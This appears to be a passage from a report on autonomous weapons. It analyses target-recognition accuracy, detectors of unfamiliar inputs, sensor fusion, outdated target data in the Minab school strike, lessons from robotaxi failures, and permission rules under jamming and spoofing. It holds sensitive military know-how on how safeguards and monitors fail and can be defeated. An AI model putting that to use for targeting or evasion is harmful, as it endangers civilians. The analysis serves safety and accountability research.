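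All these figures are at least two years old. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now describes the accuracy of that work as high. SCSP, an American policy group that wants faster military adoption of AI, goes further in *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). It thinks that computer vision is mature and that slow institutions are holding it back.

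That is easier to accept for the uses SCSP has in mind, such as noticing changes across wide areas and monitoring known objects. Maven's developers similarly told Manson that software can scan more ground than any human team and pass a few candidates to an analyst. A recogniser that makes many false detections can be very useful for that. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to check its detections, so the same error rate has much worse consequences.

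Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from SCSP, arguing that the US military has adopted AI for targeting much faster than it has tested the technology in real conditions. Its argument is mainly about language models, which are newer to targeting than machine vision. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without test results broken down by terrain, weather and type of object, which armed forces rarely publish.

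### Tests and field reports from 2025 and 2026

Ukrainian soldiers say the AI targeting on some drones works best on flat, open ground and struggles in hills and forests, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Ukraine's AI Drones Aren't a Breakthrough Yet*. Poor cameras, moving targets and the cost of extra chips are also problems. The article quotes the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which judged promises of an immediate AI drone revolution premature as of June 2025. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in a 2026 article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because of camouflage. He thought it suited large offensives against targets in the open. At his company, an operator makes the final decision to strike.

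Ukraine's defence technology agency Brave1 reported better results in September 2026, though for an easier task. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Six of the seven makers passed the trial, which required two hits in up to three attempts.

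If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is:

3p² − 2p³

With p at 75 per cent, this comes to 84 per cent, or about six makers in seven. The result is therefore what one would expect from drones that miss a quarter of the time. The trial also measured whether a drone could follow and hit a target, which it can do well without being able to tell an army truck from an ambulance.

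In a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a small drone chose its own target. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by. Maven's recognisers had failed in snow four years earlier, so developers can evidently train for it. But this was one success on a test range, where the organisers knew what objects the drone would encounter.

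The American military has been collecting pictures of Chinese ships since 2023 and has shown its most senior officer a system that can identify a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some unmanned boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. In the interview with Bateman, Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones she investigated. She attributed this partly to late software and disputes between suppliers and the Pentagon.

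Some of the people Manson interviewed argue that a weak recogniser would be good enough in a war over Taiwan. If every civilian ship had time to leave an area of sea, a drone would only need to detect that something was there. In terms of label shift, this assumes a P(y), the distribution of object classes, in which nearly every object is an enemy. The argument holds only if civilian ships have left and friendly ships stay out, and the recogniser cannot confirm either.

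In July 2026, US Army soldiers assessed a drone that uses automatic recognition to hunt other drones. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley* reports that an adviser to the task force in charge told reporters the recognition was improving but needed more work. The Army has also tried out recognition software for drones with an operational unit. It trains those models on targets in a range of environments and plans a flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. Training on varied images is a sensible response to the Air Force's experience in 2021, but the Army has given no accuracy figures that would show whether it has worked.

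In November 2026 Vals, a firm that evaluates AI models, published tests of general-purpose models from eight companies. The models regularly misidentified civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Many also identified the Minab school as a military objective from satellite pictures, some taken as recently as 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made this error most often. The drone pictures in the tests were synthetic and the scenarios hypothetical. Anthropic says the tests measured image recognition, not performance in any real operation, and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

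### Training on synthetic pictures

An enemy's missile launchers are much harder to photograph than pedestrians, so developers make synthetic pictures of them. They build a three-dimensional computer model of a launcher and have software draw it in different places, light and weather, or they alter real photographs. The labels are automatically correct because the software records what it draws.

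Training on synthetic pictures introduces a new covariate shift, known as the sim-to-real gap. Rendered metal may be too clean and shadows too sharp, and the software may omit the dust, glare and noise of a real camera. A model can learn these defects as if they were properties of the launcher. If the developers then test it on more synthetic pictures, it will score well because the test pictures have the same defects. Only testing on real pictures can reveal the gap, but developers usually use synthetic pictures because they have too few real ones.

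Models trained on simulated images can still recognise real targets accurately. In 2021 Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues trained models entirely on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle, then tested them on real radar images. Models trained in the usual way did poorly, but the researchers reached more than 95 per cent accuracy by varying the simulated images, changing the training procedure and combining several models.

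Their conditions were favourable because every real vehicle belonged to one of the ten types, and the simulations copied the particular vehicles that the radar had measured. A developer working from a few distant photographs of a foreign launcher has to guess its materials, its interior and the equipment its crew has attached to the outside. A common remedy is to vary the simulated colours, textures and lighting so widely that the real launcher looks like another variation. This helps with features that the developer thought to vary.

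### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Designers can add a monitor, a second piece of software that estimates whether an input resembles the recogniser's training data. The simplest kind raises an alarm if the recogniser's highest probability is below a threshold of, say, 80 per cent. This catches a blurred vehicle that the recogniser rates as 50 per cent truck and 45 per cent car, but misses the combine harvester, which it rated as a tank with 97.6 per cent confidence.

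A threshold on the raw scores would do better in that case, because the top score was 12 for the real tank and 5 for the harvester. But it fails when an unfamiliar object has one strong feature of a known class, such as a long horizontal tube that resembles a gun barrel.

A distance monitor compares each new picture with the training data. It does not compare pixels, because moving a truck slightly to the left changes thousands of them. It uses a list of a few hundred numbers, called features, that the recogniser computes from the picture before it assigns a label. The monitor stores the average and the spread of each feature for every known class. In its simplest form it then calculates:

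distance² = sum over all features of ((feature − class average) ÷ spread)²

The monitor measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class and raises an alarm if it is too large. The weak point is the features. A recogniser trained to distinguish trucks from tanks may have no feature that depends on a red cross, because its training never required one. An ambulance on an army truck's chassis would then be at almost the same distance as the truck, so it may not trigger an alarm. Snow can cause the opposite failure by moving every image so far from the training data that all of them trigger alarms.

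Another method is to train several recognisers, typically about five, from different random starting points. The monitor gives them all the same picture and measures how much their answers differ. They should agree on familiar pictures, because they learned the same answers from the training data. If the picture shows something unfamiliar, such as a harvester, three might classify it as a tank and two as a truck. But recognisers trained on the same pictures can share gaps and agree on a wrong answer, much as the two Patriot batteries near Karbala did. Running five also takes roughly five times the computing power, and some Ukrainian units already find drones with a single recogniser too expensive.

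Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels in place of a single one. The developers choose an acceptable error rate, say 10 per cent, and set aside labelled pictures that they did not use for training. For each of these, they calculate how badly the model did:

error score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct label

With 99 such pictures, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the software in use keeps every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a picture a 55 per cent probability of being an army truck, 40 per cent a civilian lorry and 5 per cent a bus, the output is "army truck or civilian lorry", and a weapon programmed to be cautious would hold fire.

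The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever model is used. The guarantee holds only if the new pictures come from the same source as the 99, so it lapses under distribution shift. It is also an average over all pictures, so if ambulances are rare, the method could meet it with sets that contain the correct label for 95 per cent of trucks and 20 per cent of ambulances. The basic version also fails on the harvester, because "tank" is the only label above 0.3.

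Designers can apply the same idea to distance. The software counts how many of the 99 set-aside pictures are at least as far from the training data as the new one. If two are, it calculates (2 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 3 per cent, and raises an alarm because this is below a chosen limit of 5 per cent. With this limit, the monitor will wrongly flag about 5 per cent of familiar pictures. The developers still do not know what share of unfamiliar pictures it will catch, because that depends on what the battlefield contains.

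Tamang and colleagues note that there is no settled best practice for detecting shifts in data as complex as images. Developers measure how often a monitor catches unfamiliar objects by testing it on objects they deliberately left out of training. This test covers only objects the developers thought of, and the monitor may encounter others in use.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a drone makes 1,000 detections, of which 50 are of unfamiliar objects. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950:

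correct alarms = 0.90 × 50 = 45

false alarms = 0.05 × 950 = 47.5

missed unfamiliar objects = 50 − 45 = 5

About 51 per cent of the monitor's alarms are false, and it raises no alarm in five dangerous cases. In those five, the weapon has a confident label from the recogniser and no indication from the monitor that anything is unusual.

A stricter monitor might catch 49 of the 50 but also flag 20 per cent of familiar objects. That would produce 190 false alarms, about four in five of all its alarms. If only 5 detections in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the original monitor produces about 50 false alarms and four or five correct ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. The next section covers what a weapon should do after an alarm.

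A monitor is better at detecting a change that affects every picture than at detecting a single unfamiliar object. If it normally flags 5 pictures in 100 and suddenly flags 40, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, and the drone has probably flown into snow, fog or new terrain. An operator can conclude this without checking which of the 40 alarms are correct. A single ambulance on a familiar road wouldn't raise the alarm rate enough to stand out.

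### What went wrong with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars use similar recognisers, and regulators have investigated their failures in far more public detail than armies have investigated the failures of weapons. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

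The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them it had no measured speed for her, so it often treated her as stationary or as travelling along a neighbouring lane.

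At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers nearly eight metres in 5.6 seconds. The sensors had therefore measured her movement towards the car's path, but the software discarded this evidence because it could not classify her consistently. Just over a second before impact, it detected an imminent collision. It then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added because false alarms kept making the car brake hard. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

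Weapon designers can avoid this fault by keeping an object's track when its label changes. Repeated changes are also a useful warning. If a recogniser keeps switching between "army truck" and "ambulance", the object is probably near or beyond the limits of what the recogniser learned. Software that acts only on the latest label discards that information.

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Its designers had programmed it to leave the traffic lane after that kind of collision, so it pulled over and dragged her about six metres.

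Pulling over is normally safe, but here the decision was based on wrong information about the scene, and staying still would have been far better. A weapon whose fallback is to fly to a supposedly empty area and destroy itself there can fail in the same way if the data showing the area to be empty is wrong.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has had trouble getting its cars to stop for school buses. US law generally forbids drivers to pass a stopped school bus while its lights flash and its stop sign is out. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which consisted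 of another software update.

A self-driving car that correctly identifies a school bus must also detect what the bus is doing at that moment, because that determines what the car may do. An autonomous weapon faces a similar problem with an army truck carrying wounded soldiers. The bus at least signals what it is doing with standard lights and a sign, yet a company with extensive experience of city streets still needed more than one attempt to get its cars to respond correctly.

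### What weapon developers can borrow

Makers of self-driving cars state the conditions they designed and tested the system for, called its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the car is safe outside those conditions. A similar statement for a munition could list the terrain, seasons, flying heights and vehicle types used in its tests. A commander could then see, for example, that the munition had never been tested over snow. NGA has introduced a standard form, called a model card, for its recognition models and has accredited two of them, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

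Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate the gaps left by a statement of a system's design domain. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, so the statement rules it out. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. A model may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples. A munition approved for "rural Eastern Europe in summer" could fail to recognize an unusual tractor for either of the last two reasons.

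A list of the conditions in a weapon's training data can be misleading if developers tested the weapon in only some of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many climates, including the tropics, but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to improve its test results, they may make it worse in the tropics without noticing. Developers should therefore list the conditions in which they tested a weapon separately from those in its training data.

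Monitoring and incident data are useful for weapons too, but harder to obtain. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* attributes Waymo's success to years of driving data and rigorous evaluation, and adds that the cars still work only in limited, carefully mapped places. When a robotaxi makes a mistake, the company usually has the recordings, and witnesses, police or a regulator can report what happened. A loitering munition destroys its camera and memory when it attacks. If jamming has cut its radio link, nobody receives the pictures, and the army that launched it often cannot inspect the site. The army may then record a destroyed tractor as a destroyed truck and use any pictures it did receive, with the wrong label, to train the next model.

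Scarce feedback also makes low error rates almost impossible to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, an army would need n engagements without an error, where:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

It would have to establish the correct identity of all 3,000 targets, and the result would apply only to conditions similar to those in which the data was collected. If it moved from desert to jungle, it would have to collect a new set. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can collect thousands of comparable encounters in one city in a short time.

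An enemy that learns that a munition cannot find tanks among trees will park its tanks there, whereas drivers and pedestrians seldom try to deceive a robotaxi.

A robotaxi that detects something unfamiliar can usually slow down and ask a remote worker for help. A loitering munition over a road can often hold fire without much loss, although it will eventually run out of fuel and come down somewhere. A ship's gun that classifies an incoming missile as unfamiliar has no similarly safe way to wait.

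## Confirming the situation before and during an attack

A recogniser can correctly label an army truck without confirming the truck's context. A camera cannot capture most of the relevant facts, and any of them can change before the munition hits.

### The facts and their sources

The table below uses the example from the opening section, a loitering munition that searches for enemy army trucks inside a square ten kilometres on a side.

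| Fact | What could show it | What usually stays hidden from the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the type of object and its side | Camera, heat sensor, radar echo, radio emissions; IFF for friendly forces | Who is driving a captured truck, or a model that both sides use |
| Military status: whether its present use makes it a target | Behaviour in view, such as towing a gun; intercepted radio traffic; observers' reports | The load, the orders and the purpose of the journey |
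| Surrender or injury | A close view of raised hands, a white flag, stretchers or a red cross | Wounded people inside the truck; a surrender agreed by radio |
| Civilians nearby | Camera and heat sensor for people in the open; long observation of the place | People indoors, under trees or about to come round a corner |
| Protected sites, such as hospitals and schools | Stored maps and no-strike lists, which the weapon compares with its own position | Sites missing from the list; errors in the weapon's position |
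| Changes since launch | Updates over a data link | Almost everything outside the sensors' view, such as a ceasefire |

Onboard sensors can fail to detect people. A heat sensor can find a person in an open field at night, but ordinary window glass blocks the heat radiation it measures, so a full bus and an empty one can look much the same.

A camera can detect some signs of surrender, but only from close up. Suppose the camera is 640 pixels wide with a 30-degree field of view. From 930 metres away, the picture covers about 500 metres of ground and a person is less than one pixel wide. A raised arm is only recognisable when each pixel covers about 8 centimetres, at a distance of about 93 metres. A munition diving at 50 metres a second is then less than two seconds from impact. A zoom lens gives the same detail from further away, but its narrower view can leave out other people nearby.

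A weapon's onboard sensors cannot detect a ceasefire or the purpose of a journey. It depends on a person to establish these facts before launch or to send them while it is still in radio contact. Sensors can also miss people who are present. If a camera above a wood detects no one, the wood may be empty or the trees may be hiding people.

### What an IFF reply proves

An enemy without the current key cannot answer an encrypted IFF signal correctly, so a valid reply is a strong reason to hold fire. But the reply proves only that friendly equipment answered, and if two aircraft fly close together, the software may attach it to the wrong one.

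Silence is much weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft may fail to answer for any of the reasons that the Tornado and Gettysburg inquiries examined. Its value depends on how often friends fail to reply:

weight of silence = chance that an enemy is silent ÷ chance that a friend is silent

If enemies never reply and friends reply 99 per cent of the time, silence has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, meaning it multiplies the odds of "enemy" over "friend" by 100. If friends reply only 90 per cent of the time, the weight drops to 10.

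Even a weight of 100 may not be enough. In the 2003 war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each Iraqi missile that Patriot destroyed. If the odds that an object is friendly start at 4,000 to 1, silence from a 99 per cent reliable system reduces them to 40 to 1, and the actual system was less reliable than that. The silent object is still far more likely to be a friend, at least until someone considers its speed, height and course.

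Failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query has a weight of 1 in distinguishing an enemy from a civilian, so it is no evidence either way, because neither has the encryption key needed to reply. Airliners carry civil transponders, but these broadcast an unencrypted identity that an enemy could imitate. Identification is harder on the ground, where few army trucks carry IFF and no farm lorry does, so armies mostly track their own vehicles by having them report their positions over the radio. A vehicle with a broken radio stops showing up as friendly, just as an aircraft with a broken transponder does.

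### Combining sensors

Suppose that 1 vehicle in 50 in the search area is a lawful target, and that a camera with its recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time, both about targets and about everything else. Of 1,000 vehicles, 20 are targets and 980 are not:

correct detections = 0.95 × 20 = 19

false detections = 0.05 × 980 = 49

share of detections that are correct = 19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

Designers now add a heat sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors have nothing to do with the camera's, and the munition attacks only if both agree:

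correct detections = 0.95 × 19 ≈ 18

false detections = 0.05 × 49 ≈ 2.5

share of detections that are correct = 18 ÷ (18 + 2.5) ≈ 88%

A third sensor of this kind would raise the share to about 99 per cent. With two sensors, the munition misses two of the 20 targets instead of one, which is a small loss here.

The calculation works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If the same objects fool both sensors, the heat sensor confirms all 49 of the camera's false detections, and the share stays at about 28 per cent. A civilian lorry with the same body and engine as an army lorry could fool both, because its outline and heat pattern would match.

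Most real pairs of sensors lie somewhere between these cases. If one false detection in ten has a cause that also fools the heat sensor, about 72 per cent of the detections on which both sensors agree are correct. If half do, the figure falls to 41 per cent. Making the heat sensor 99 per cent accurate would raise the 72 per cent to about 78, while removing the shared causes would raise it to 88. Designers can therefore often gain more by finding out what fools both sensors than by improving either one.

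It is easy to overlook that errors in different sensors or reports can share a cause. Fog weakens both a camera and a heat sensor. Two recognisers may have been trained on pictures that the same analyst labelled wrongly. One radar's mistake, passed over a data link, can appear as reports from three units, as may have happened in part near Karbala. It is better to pair a camera with a receiver that detects military radio traffic, because a lorry's shape doesn't affect its radio signals. An enemy can still fool both by putting a transmitter beside an inflatable lorry.

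The example also assumes that the sensors can recognise a lawful target, but in practice they recognise a type of object, such as an army truck. If one army truck in ten is carrying wounded soldiers to hospital, only 90 per cent of army trucks are lawful targets, even when all the sensors agree on the type, and adding more sensors of the same sort will not raise that share.

### How quickly target information goes out of date

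Every report describes the past. How much that matters depends on the age of the report compared with how fast the fact in question changes. For a moving object the calculation is simple:

greatest distance from the reported position = speed × age of the report

A truck driving at 12 metres a second may be 720 metres away after one minute. After twenty minutes, the delay in the earlier example of the scattered tanks, it may be 14.4 kilometres away, more than the width of the munition's square.

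Other facts change suddenly. Suppose an army truck has a 2 per cent chance in any hour of being given a medical job. The chance that this has happened since the last report is:

after 1 hour: 2%

after 10 hours: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Buildings change more slowly, but targeting staff may rely on reports about them for years. If a military building has a 1 per cent chance each year of passing into civilian use (an invented rate), the chance after seven years is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 per cent. Even a small yearly chance matters on a long list. Among 1,000 such buildings with seven-year-old records, about 68 would have passed into civilian use.

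Designers can give each fact an expiry time, perhaps two seconds for a truck's position, an hour for its task and some months for the use of a building. After that, the software treats the fact as unknown. This works without AI, as long as someone records when each fact was last checked and an expired fact blocks the attack.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a strike based on old target data. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. According to KEYT, Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed.

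The main public finding by an official body comes from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike without updating their target intelligence or confirming that the building was military, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes.

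The Pentagon has not published its own report. KEYT cites an official who said that the findings reached Central Command in April and that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that senior officials meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Most of what is known about the American inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials.

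According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the building a military target when it was still part of the Revolutionary Guard compound, and the label remained after the wall went up. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials, says that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and children's markings. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

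The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This is puzzling because pictures from 2018 apparently did show it. The officials' pictures may have been older than reported or less sharp, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. An old label and a new tip could both have contributed, but they call for different remedies. An expiry date would have flagged the label, but it would not catch a wrong tip that was only an hour old.

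CNN's account suggests a warning would not have been enough either. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports CNN's finding that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". American officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If the account is true, the software correctly detected that the data was old, but its alert did not suspend permission to attack.

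The evidence about AI is weaker than the evidence about old data. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the United States has said it used AI to identify potential targets in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. This is an allegation about how people used the system, and nobody has shown that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school as a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

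Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. This makes it more plausible that Maven was not running such checks before the strike. The new functions might still not have saved the school, because software can compare only the records it can access, and the analyst's note was in a system not connected to the main database.

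The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a simpler check, an automatic comparison of each target with public services such as Google Maps. As with the sensors discussed above, this is valuable because a commercial map and a military database are unlikely to share the same mistake. An enemy could mark its bases as schools, but if the comparison only sends a target to a person for review, a false marking would cause little more than a delay. Fresh satellite pictures alone might not have helped, since many AI models in the Vals tests described earlier labelled this same school a military objective even from recent ones.

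The check would also have taken time. Officials said that work on proposed target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts but took minutes with Maven's help. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 working hours at two hours each, or about 83 at five minutes each. The Pentagon had heavily cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. Human Rights Watch makes the legal argument that an army cannot excuse missing checks by citing a shortage of time that it created.

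A Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because people choose its target. The missiles apparently hit the building American forces had aimed at, so better guidance would not have changed the outcome. An autonomous munition would have the same weakness if its stored map or list of protected sites came from the same databases. It might fly over a playground on its approach, but it would stop the attack only if its designers had programmed it to do so when it detected one.

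### What a weapon can do when in doubt

When a weapon receives an alert or its information becomes out of date, it can abort the attack, wait, ask an operator, or keep sensing without permission to fire. Hodge and colleagues, writing about autonomous systems in general, point out that developers need to plan the response to each kind of alert before anyone uses the system.

Aborting is the safest choice for the people at the target, although the munition still has to land somewhere. Waiting keeps the choice open until the fuel runs out. It helps if better evidence is likely to arrive, such as when a truck is about to drive out from under trees. It makes things worse when the main problem is old information.

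An operator can supply facts that no onboard sensor can, but only if the link works and the operator has time to look. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. Five seconds may be enough to recognise an ambulance in a clear picture, but it is not enough to telephone someone and find out whether a building is still a barracks.

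Often the best response for a loitering munition is to keep sensing without permission to fire. It can follow the truck, store pictures and pass on the position if the link allows. The army loses little except time, and a person or another weapon can still act on what the munition finds. This would also fit the US rule on breaking off an attack or asking an operator.

Limits on how long and where a weapon may search reduce the harm when every other check fails. They also make the weapon less likely to act on outdated information. At the invented rate above, limiting a munition's search to one hour after the last report, rather than ten, reduces the chance that a given truck has changed use by the end of the search from 18 per cent to 2 per cent.

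The permitted area should shrink as the weapon becomes less sure of its own position. If the position may be wrong by e kilometres, the munition can stay within the approved square by attacking only at points more than e kilometres from every edge:

permitted area = (10 − 2e)² square kilometres

With a possible position error of 300 metres, the weapon may attack in 88 of the 100 square kilometres. With the 1,800 metres of error that a cheap inertial sensor accumulates in ten minutes, it may attack in 41. At five kilometres it may not attack anywhere, and no one has to decide to withdraw permission. This works only if the error estimate is reliable. Successful spoofing gives the weapon a false position with a small estimated error, so the margin should be based on the inertial sensor's error rather than the satellite receiver's estimate of its own accuracy.

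A small, separate controller can enforce such limits. The complex software, including the trained model, proposes an attack. The controller then checks a handful of measurements against fixed limits and blocks the attack unless every one passes:

- The target is inside the boundary by more than the possible position error.
- The permitted time has not run out.
- The latest measurement of the target is less than two seconds old.
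- No monitor for unfamiliar inputs is raising an alarm.
- Any approval the mission requires is still valid.

Engineers call this run-time assurance. They can prove that a program this small never lets an attack through when one of its readings is out of bounds, although they cannot prove how a trained model will respond to every picture. The American F-16 fighter uses a similar idea in a system that compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

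The comparison also shows where the method stops working. An aircraft's height above the ground is easy to measure, and pulling up is almost always safe, but nobody can write a short, provable test for whether a truck is carrying wounded soldiers. The proof also assumes that the readings are correct, so a controller that gets its position from a spoofed receiver will approve an attack in the wrong place every time. The controller therefore needs at least one source of information that the complex software does not use.

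### Regaining permission after an interruption

Most discussion of fallback rules concerns when a weapon should lose permission to fire. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli considered when it should regain that permission. If the link or the satellite signal comes back for a moment, simple software may restore full permission at once. An enemy who can make signals come and go can then influence when the weapon can fire.

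Oktenli proposes narrowing permission immediately when required evidence fails, and restoring it only after the evidence has been good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has approved again. Thermostats use the same principle, called hysteresis. A heater that switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21 does not repeatedly switch on and off around 20.

Suppose an operator has approved an attack on a truck, and the munition may carry it out only while the radio link works. An enemy starts to jam the link in bursts. The table uses invented times to compare two rules. One restores permission as soon as the link returns, and the other requires 30 seconds of unbroken link and then a new approval.

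| Time | Link | Immediate recovery | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Drops | No permission | No permission |
| 12 s | Returns | May fire | No permission; count starts |
| 15 s | Drops | No permission | No permission; count goes back to zero |
| 24 s | Returns | May fire | No permission; count starts |
| 28 s | Drops | No permission | No permission; count goes back to zero |
| 40 s | Returns and holds | May fire | No permission; count starts |
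| 70 s | Still holding | May fire | Operator looks at the current picture and may approve |

With immediate recovery, the munition may fire for seven seconds in the middle of the jamming, which is long enough to begin a dive. If the jammer also disturbs the camera's picture and an ambulance overtakes the truck at 20 seconds, the tracking software may attach the ambulance's measurements to the truck's track, as in the opening section. In that case, when the link returns at 24 seconds, the operator's old approval becomes valid again for a track that now follows the ambulance.

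Oktenli proposes tying each approval to the evidence that justified it. If the track, the navigation solution or the version of the recognition model changes, the approval lapses. In the example, this works only if the software detects that the track has changed. An approval for "track 17" would carry over to the ambulance if the software gave it the same number, so any gap in the measurements should cancel the approval, whatever number the track has afterwards.

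A waiting period is very good at ruling out signals that are clean only by chance. If interference left each second of signal clean with a probability of one half, 30 clean seconds in a row would occur about once in a billion attempts. A waiting period is much less useful against a spoofer who can send a steady false signal for 30 seconds, or for ten minutes. Only a source the spoofer does not control, such as an inertial sensor or an operator on an authenticated link, will help in that case.

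Slow recovery also has a disadvantage, because the truck drives 360 metres in 30 seconds and may reach cover. Oktenli gives no test results and deliberately sets no universal waiting time, since a weapon near civilians and a defence against a mass attack need different ones. Instead, Oktenli proposes that armies write down the rule for each weapon, have it reviewed with the weapon's other legal and technical documents, and let testers try to defeat it. The testers would record what the weapon was allowed to do at each moment of the jamming, as well as whether it recognised its targets.

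### Whether jamming would create a sanctuary

One objection to these rules is that an enemy who knows them will jam signals all the time. If a weapon loses permission to attack when it loses its signals, a cheap transmitter protects every truck around it, and the army with the more careful weapons is at a disadvantage.

Oktenli replies that armies already jam everything they can, and that leaving a weapon's permission to fire unchanged does not undo the jamming. The figures for combined sensors support this. If jamming removes the confirmation that raised the share of correct detections from 28 to 88 per cent, the share falls back to 28 per cent, and about 72 of every 100 attacks by a weapon that keeps firing hit the wrong vehicle. Continuing to fire puts the enemy's trucks in somewhat more danger than a cautious rule would, but it also increases the danger to everyone else on the road.

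Oktenli also suggests that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might still navigate, follow tracks and relay data under jamming. It might even attack some types of target that several onboard sensors can confirm together, while other types would need outside confirmation. A mobile radar could plausibly be confirmed by onboard sensors, since its transmissions identify it, but a truck on a public road would normally need outside confirmation.

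Continuous jamming also carries risks for the enemy, because a powerful jammer is a military target that reveals its position, and it may disrupt the enemy's own radios. Both Ukraine and Russia have used drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but within that range the operator keeps a clear picture.

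Part of the objection still holds. Some lawful targets will escape, mainly mobile ones in places with civilians, because attacks on those depend most on outside information. An enemy who cares less about mistakes will not accept the same restraint, and commanders who keep losing targets to jamming will want to add more types of target to the list that the weapon may attack without outside confirmation. But jamming protects targets only from weapons that need the jammed signal. An army can still send a crewed aircraft, or wait until the truck leaves the jammer's range.

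Intermittent jamming is a less obvious danger. It uses less power than continuous jamming, is harder to locate, and works best against a weapon that recovers too easily. Slow recovery stops the enemy from switching permission on at a chosen moment, but it makes permission easier to switch off. One short burst every 29 seconds would keep the munition in the example from completing its count. Designers could let it tolerate very brief gaps if the camera has held the target throughout, but they would then have to decide how long a gap would give an ambulance time to arrive.

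### Missile defence and munitions near civilians

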